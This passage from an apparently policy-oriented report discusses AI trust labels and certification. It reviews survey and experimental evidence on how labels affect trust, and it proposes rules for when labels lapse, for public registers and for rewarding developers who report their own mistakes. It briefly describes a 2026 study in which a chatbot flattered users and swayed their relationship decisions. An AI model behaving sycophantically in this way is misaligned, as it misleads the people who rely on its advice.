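Interviewees also understood some criteria much better than others. Eleven of the 12 found that "security" meant what they had expected, but only two said this of "fair user interaction". "Safety research" will probably be closer to "fair user interaction", so the register should include the list of topics that count as safety research.

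In the survey, people rated two uses of AI from 0 to 100, before and after learning that the system had earned the label. The high-stakes uses were medical diagnosis, hiring and loan approval. The low-stakes ones were music recommendations, route planning and price comparison.

| Average rating | Without the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49 | 58 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 53 | 61 |
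| Trust, low stakes | 67 | 73 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 72 | 76 |

The label's real effect may be smaller than these increases. The same people gave both ratings within 15 minutes and could easily guess that the second was supposed to be higher. The uses were also hypothetical. The foundation behind the label paid a small part of the survey's cost, although Scharowski and colleagues report that it had no role in the research.

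Later experiments compared separate groups, which removes the first problem, but their results conflict. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments and found that a simple label increased both trust in an AI system and the intention to use it. A label that listed principles of trustworthy AI had a larger effect. The first experiment had only 128 participants, recruited through social media and direct messages, and about two-thirds of them lived in Germany.

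Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, found almost no effect among 520 people recruited in Germany. Participants imagined inheriting €100,000 and decided how much to let an adviser invest. One group was told nothing about the quality of their AI adviser. A second was told that TÜV, a German certifier known for car inspections, had certified it. A third was told that a mathematical proof guaranteed it worked correctly. A fourth group had a human adviser.

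| Adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average investment |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no information | 3.16 | €51,700 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,500 |
| AI, mathematically proven | 3.04 | €56,000 |
| Human | 3.27 | €59,700 |

The differences between the three AI groups could easily be due to chance. Participants in the certified group read that the AI met the necessary standards and followed appropriate processes, but also that this did not ensure that it functioned correctly. This warning may have cancelled the seal's effect. Nobody saw the seal without the warning, so the experiment can't confirm this.

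If the warning did have that effect, it worked as it should, because a certificate about processes is a poor reason to expect good investments. Its wording is a useful model for labels based on management standards such as ISO/IEC 42001. Tausch and colleagues mention an older example of what can happen without such a warning. In a 1999 study, a seal meant to certify an online shop's business and security practices raised shoppers' expectations of the shop's products.

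People who learned of the proof rated their own understanding of the adviser at 3.30 out of 5, compared with 2.95 for people who learned nothing. This result is less reassuring, because Tausch and colleagues note that such proofs are as hard for laypeople to follow as the AI itself.

The issuer's reputation may explain some of the disagreement between studies. *In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not change people's trust in an AI system, but increased it among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. In the Swiss survey, 49% wanted the government to award such labels, 37% a non-governmental organisation and 5% a company.

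Professionals may be less strict. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people, most of whom built or used AI at work, and found mixed preferences between self-certification and third-party certification. Five of the interviewees had worked with at least one of the researchers, so the group is hardly representative. One interviewee called a prototype label modelled on the EU's energy label "very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true".

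None of these results shows that people trusted the right systems. A label that adds nine points of trust helps buyers if the labelled systems are safer and harms them if they aren't. De Almeida and colleagues found that people who had seen a labelled system trusted an unlabelled one less, which is fair if the unlabelled system failed the test but unfair if its developer never applied for the label.

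### Do warnings change what people do?

A warning can correct someone's opinion of a system without changing how they use it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* describes a 2026 experiment with 2,610 people. Each participant talked to a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to agree with and flatter its users, about a real dilemma in their relationships. Participants saw either no label, a notice that they were talking to an AI, a warning that it was sycophantic, or a warning that also described the possible effects of sycophancy.

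The plain notice made no detectable difference. The two warnings lowered people's moral trust in the chatbot by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations. At the larger effect, about 57% of people who saw no label trusted the chatbot more than the average person who saw the warning did, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect. People who saw the warnings also thought the chatbot less objective and were less likely to want to use it again, but the warnings had only a limited effect on how much its advice influenced them.

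The invented label isn't a warning, so the comparison is indirect. Still, a certifier shouldn't expect a sentence such as "does not cover the accuracy of answers" to protect someone already well into a conversation with the chatbot. The sentence will probably help more before a purchase, when a hospital's buyer can respond by asking for an accuracy test. If a system gives dangerous medical advice, the developer has to fix the system.

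### When the label should lapse

Developers who earn the Swiss label keep it for three years, with two audits during that time. This may suit a service whose data protection changes slowly, but a chatbot could go through dozens of versions in three years.

A fixed period is also a poor guide to when a claim stops being true. Suppose a certifier grants a label for 12 months, and the developer loosens its filter after one month. For the remaining 11 months, customers see a figure for a product they can no longer get. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them fail, and they match the type of check to the speed of change. Auditors would periodically review what changes slowly, such as governance and safety culture. Events such as a new release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Automated tests would continuously monitor whatever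 changes fastest, such as the behaviour of an online service.

For the invented label, the certifier could review the compute share once a year, when the developer closes its accounts. The violation rate needs a shorter limit, six months in this example, and a list of events that end or suspend the claim sooner.

| Event | What may no longer be true | What the certifier does |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The violation rate | Gives the new version no label until it passes; the old version keeps its own while on sale |
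| New tools, such as web search or the ability to run code | The test covered everything the system can do | Suspends the label for the service with the new tools until it passes a test with them |
| Changed safeguard | Customers get the filter that the developer tested | Runs a quick test within 14 days, and a full one if the results are poor |
| Serious incident | The prompts cover the main ways in which the system fails | Starts a review within a week and adds prompts of the kind that caused the incident |
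| Rewritten company policy | Any claim that the developer follows its policy | Compares the two versions; the test results still stand |

The main reason for automatic lapse is that the developer knows about a change before the certifier does. If the label stayed valid until the certifier proved it wrong, the developer would gain from delay. Automatic lapse gives the developer a reason to report the change and arrange a new test quickly.

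But automatic lapse could make a system less safe. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw might delay the repair if changing the filter would make the label lapse immediately. Developers should be able to make urgent repairs right away if they tell the certifier within, say, 24 hours. The register could then show the label as "under review" during the quick test.

The certifier needs to choose the alarm threshold for automated monitoring carefully. Suppose it sends 300 fresh prompts to the public service every week. If the threshold were four violations, a good system with a true violation rate of 0.8% would set off the alarm about 11 times a year. With a threshold of eight, that system would have only about a 15% chance of a false alarm in a year. A system whose rate had risen to 3% would have a 68% chance of setting off this alarm in the first week and a 90% chance within two weeks. The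 weekly test would miss a small increase, such as from 0.8% to 1.2%, so it can't replace the full test every six months.

### Naming the policy version

Some labels rest on a developer's own policy, such as "follows its published safety policy". Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026 and dropped its earlier pledge to pause. If a certifier had issued such a label in January, it could still have been true in March, provided the company followed the policy in force at the time. But a buyer who had relied on the pledge would have lost it without any change in the label.

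A better statement would be "followed version 2 of its safety policy, dated 1 June 2026, from July to December 2026". Naming the version lets readers know which promises the auditor checked. A new version would trigger a review, and the certifier could publish a short list of the commitments the developer had added, weakened or removed. The developer would still be free to revise its policy, and some revisions will improve it.

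The same applies to the certifier's own documents. If the certifier broadens its definition of "safety research" in 2028, the same work could be a 10.6% share under the old rules and a 12% share under the new ones. The invented label should therefore link to the edition of the rules in force when it was issued.

### Surveillance and the public register

Companies that check people's ages online already have a system for renewing and withdrawing certificates, according to their trade body, the Age Verification Providers Association. The association explains in *How are providers tested audited and certified* that companies must renew their certificates periodically, that certifiers investigate complaints and can withdraw certificates, and that public registers list the certified companies. As a trade body, it has a reason to describe the system favourably, and it doesn't say there how many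 certificates have been withdrawn. If a certifier has never withdrawn one, that could mean either that its clients comply or that it isn't checking them properly.

A register is necessary because anyone can copy a badge. Scharowski and colleagues point out that some products carry the EU's CE marking without meeting the required standards. An old badge can also stay on a website long after the certifier has withdrawn it. The certifier can reduce this problem by hosting the badge's image and updating it when the status changes, but it can't stop someone from posting a screenshot.

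The register also has to explain why a system has no label. Scharowski and colleagues note that a missing label may mean either that the system failed or that nobody audited it. An entry could have one of five statuses: valid, under review, suspended, expired or withdrawn. Each should come with a date and a reason. The certifier should keep old entries, since a hospital that bought Model 4.2 in April needs to know what the label claimed then.

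When a developer loses the label, customers who relied on its claim need to know. Naming developers that fail their first application is harder to justify, because it would discourage others from applying. The certifier can publish those results without names.

The response should depend on what the developer did:

| What the certifier finds | Response |
|---|---|
| A wrong date or a similar slip that doesn't affect the result | Corrected entry |
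| A poor result in surveillance, with no broken rule | Suspension until a larger test; withdrawal if that also fails |
| A loosened filter that the developer didn't report | Withdrawal and a correction notice to customers |
| A hidden test run or altered logs | Withdrawal, a correction notice, a fine and a ban on new applications for a set time |

A correction notice should reach the people who saw the original claim. If a developer showed the badge to two million users for three months, a new line in the register will reach almost none of them. The notice should appear where the badge did, for at least as long, and state the old figure, the corrected figure and the period affected. It could read, "From April to June 2027 we stated that Model 4.2 gave forbidden responses to 0.9% of test prompts. The correct figure was 1.9%."

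Certifiers may be reluctant to publicise failures. OwnYourAI, an AI vendor that summarises research on certification, reports that people lose more trust in an unreliable system if it has a certificate, because the certificate raised their expectations. A vendor's summary is weak evidence, but if the effect is real, a failed label harms both the developer and the certifier more than having no label would. Both would then have a reason to keep quiet, so the rules should require certifiers to publish failures within a fixed number of days.

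Precise wording also makes it easier for the certifier, a customer or a consumer protection authority to challenge a false claim. A critic can check "0.9% of these 1,000 prompts in March 2027" against the developer's logs, but to challenge "safe" they would first have to agree with the developer on what the word means. A developer that wants to avoid challenges therefore has a reason to prefer "safe", so the certifier should not let the developer choose the wording.

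### Making it worthwhile to admit a mistake

Heavy penalties deter cheating, but they can also stop a developer from admitting an honest mistake. Suppose a developer finds halfway through the label's term that its automated grader missed so many violations that its system should have failed. Half of the label's $10 million value is still to come. If someone else discovers the mistake, the developer loses that $5 million and pays the incentive model's $30 million penalty, for a total loss of $35 million.

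| Rule for a developer that reports its own mistake | Cost of reporting | Reporting is cheaper than hiding if the chance of discovery is above |
|---|---|---|
| Loses the label and pays the full penalty | $35 million | Never cheaper |
| Loses the label but pays no penalty | $5 million | 14% |
| Suspension that costs $1 million in sales, and no penalty | $1 million | 3% |

Under the first rule, a developer interested only in money would never report a mistake, however large the penalty, because raising the penalty would raise the cost of reporting by the same amount. The developer might also stop checking its grader, since it can't be accused of hiding an error it never found.

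Protecting developers that correct themselves has its own risk. A developer could use a false figure to win customers, then "discover" the mistake the week before an audit. The certifier can make this harder with a few conditions:

- the developer reports the mistake within ten working days of finding it;
- it doesn't yet know of any audit, complaint or investigation that would expose the mistake;
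- it hands over the relevant logs and corrects the public claim immediately;
- it didn't make the mistake deliberately, and hasn't made the same one before.

The last condition is the hardest to judge. If a developer reports its own deliberate violation, the certifier could reduce the fine instead of cancelling it, so that the developer is still better off reporting the violation than waiting.

Auditors need a similar rule for their own mistakes. Brundage and colleagues want developers to have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors in an audit without influencing its conclusions. The developer of Model 4.2 could show, for instance, that an auditor had tested Model 4.1 by accident, but could not ask the auditor to leave out an embarrassing result. The auditor should record every change the developer requests, so that an overseer can check whether the developer was correcting errors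 or negotiating the conclusions.

Brundage and colleagues also recommend targeted legal protection for researchers and auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, but they say this protection should not leave a gap in liability. The same limit makes sense for a developer that corrects itself. The certifier can waive its fine, but customers still need to hear about the mistake, and anyone the chatbot harmed while the label was wrong should keep any right to compensation.
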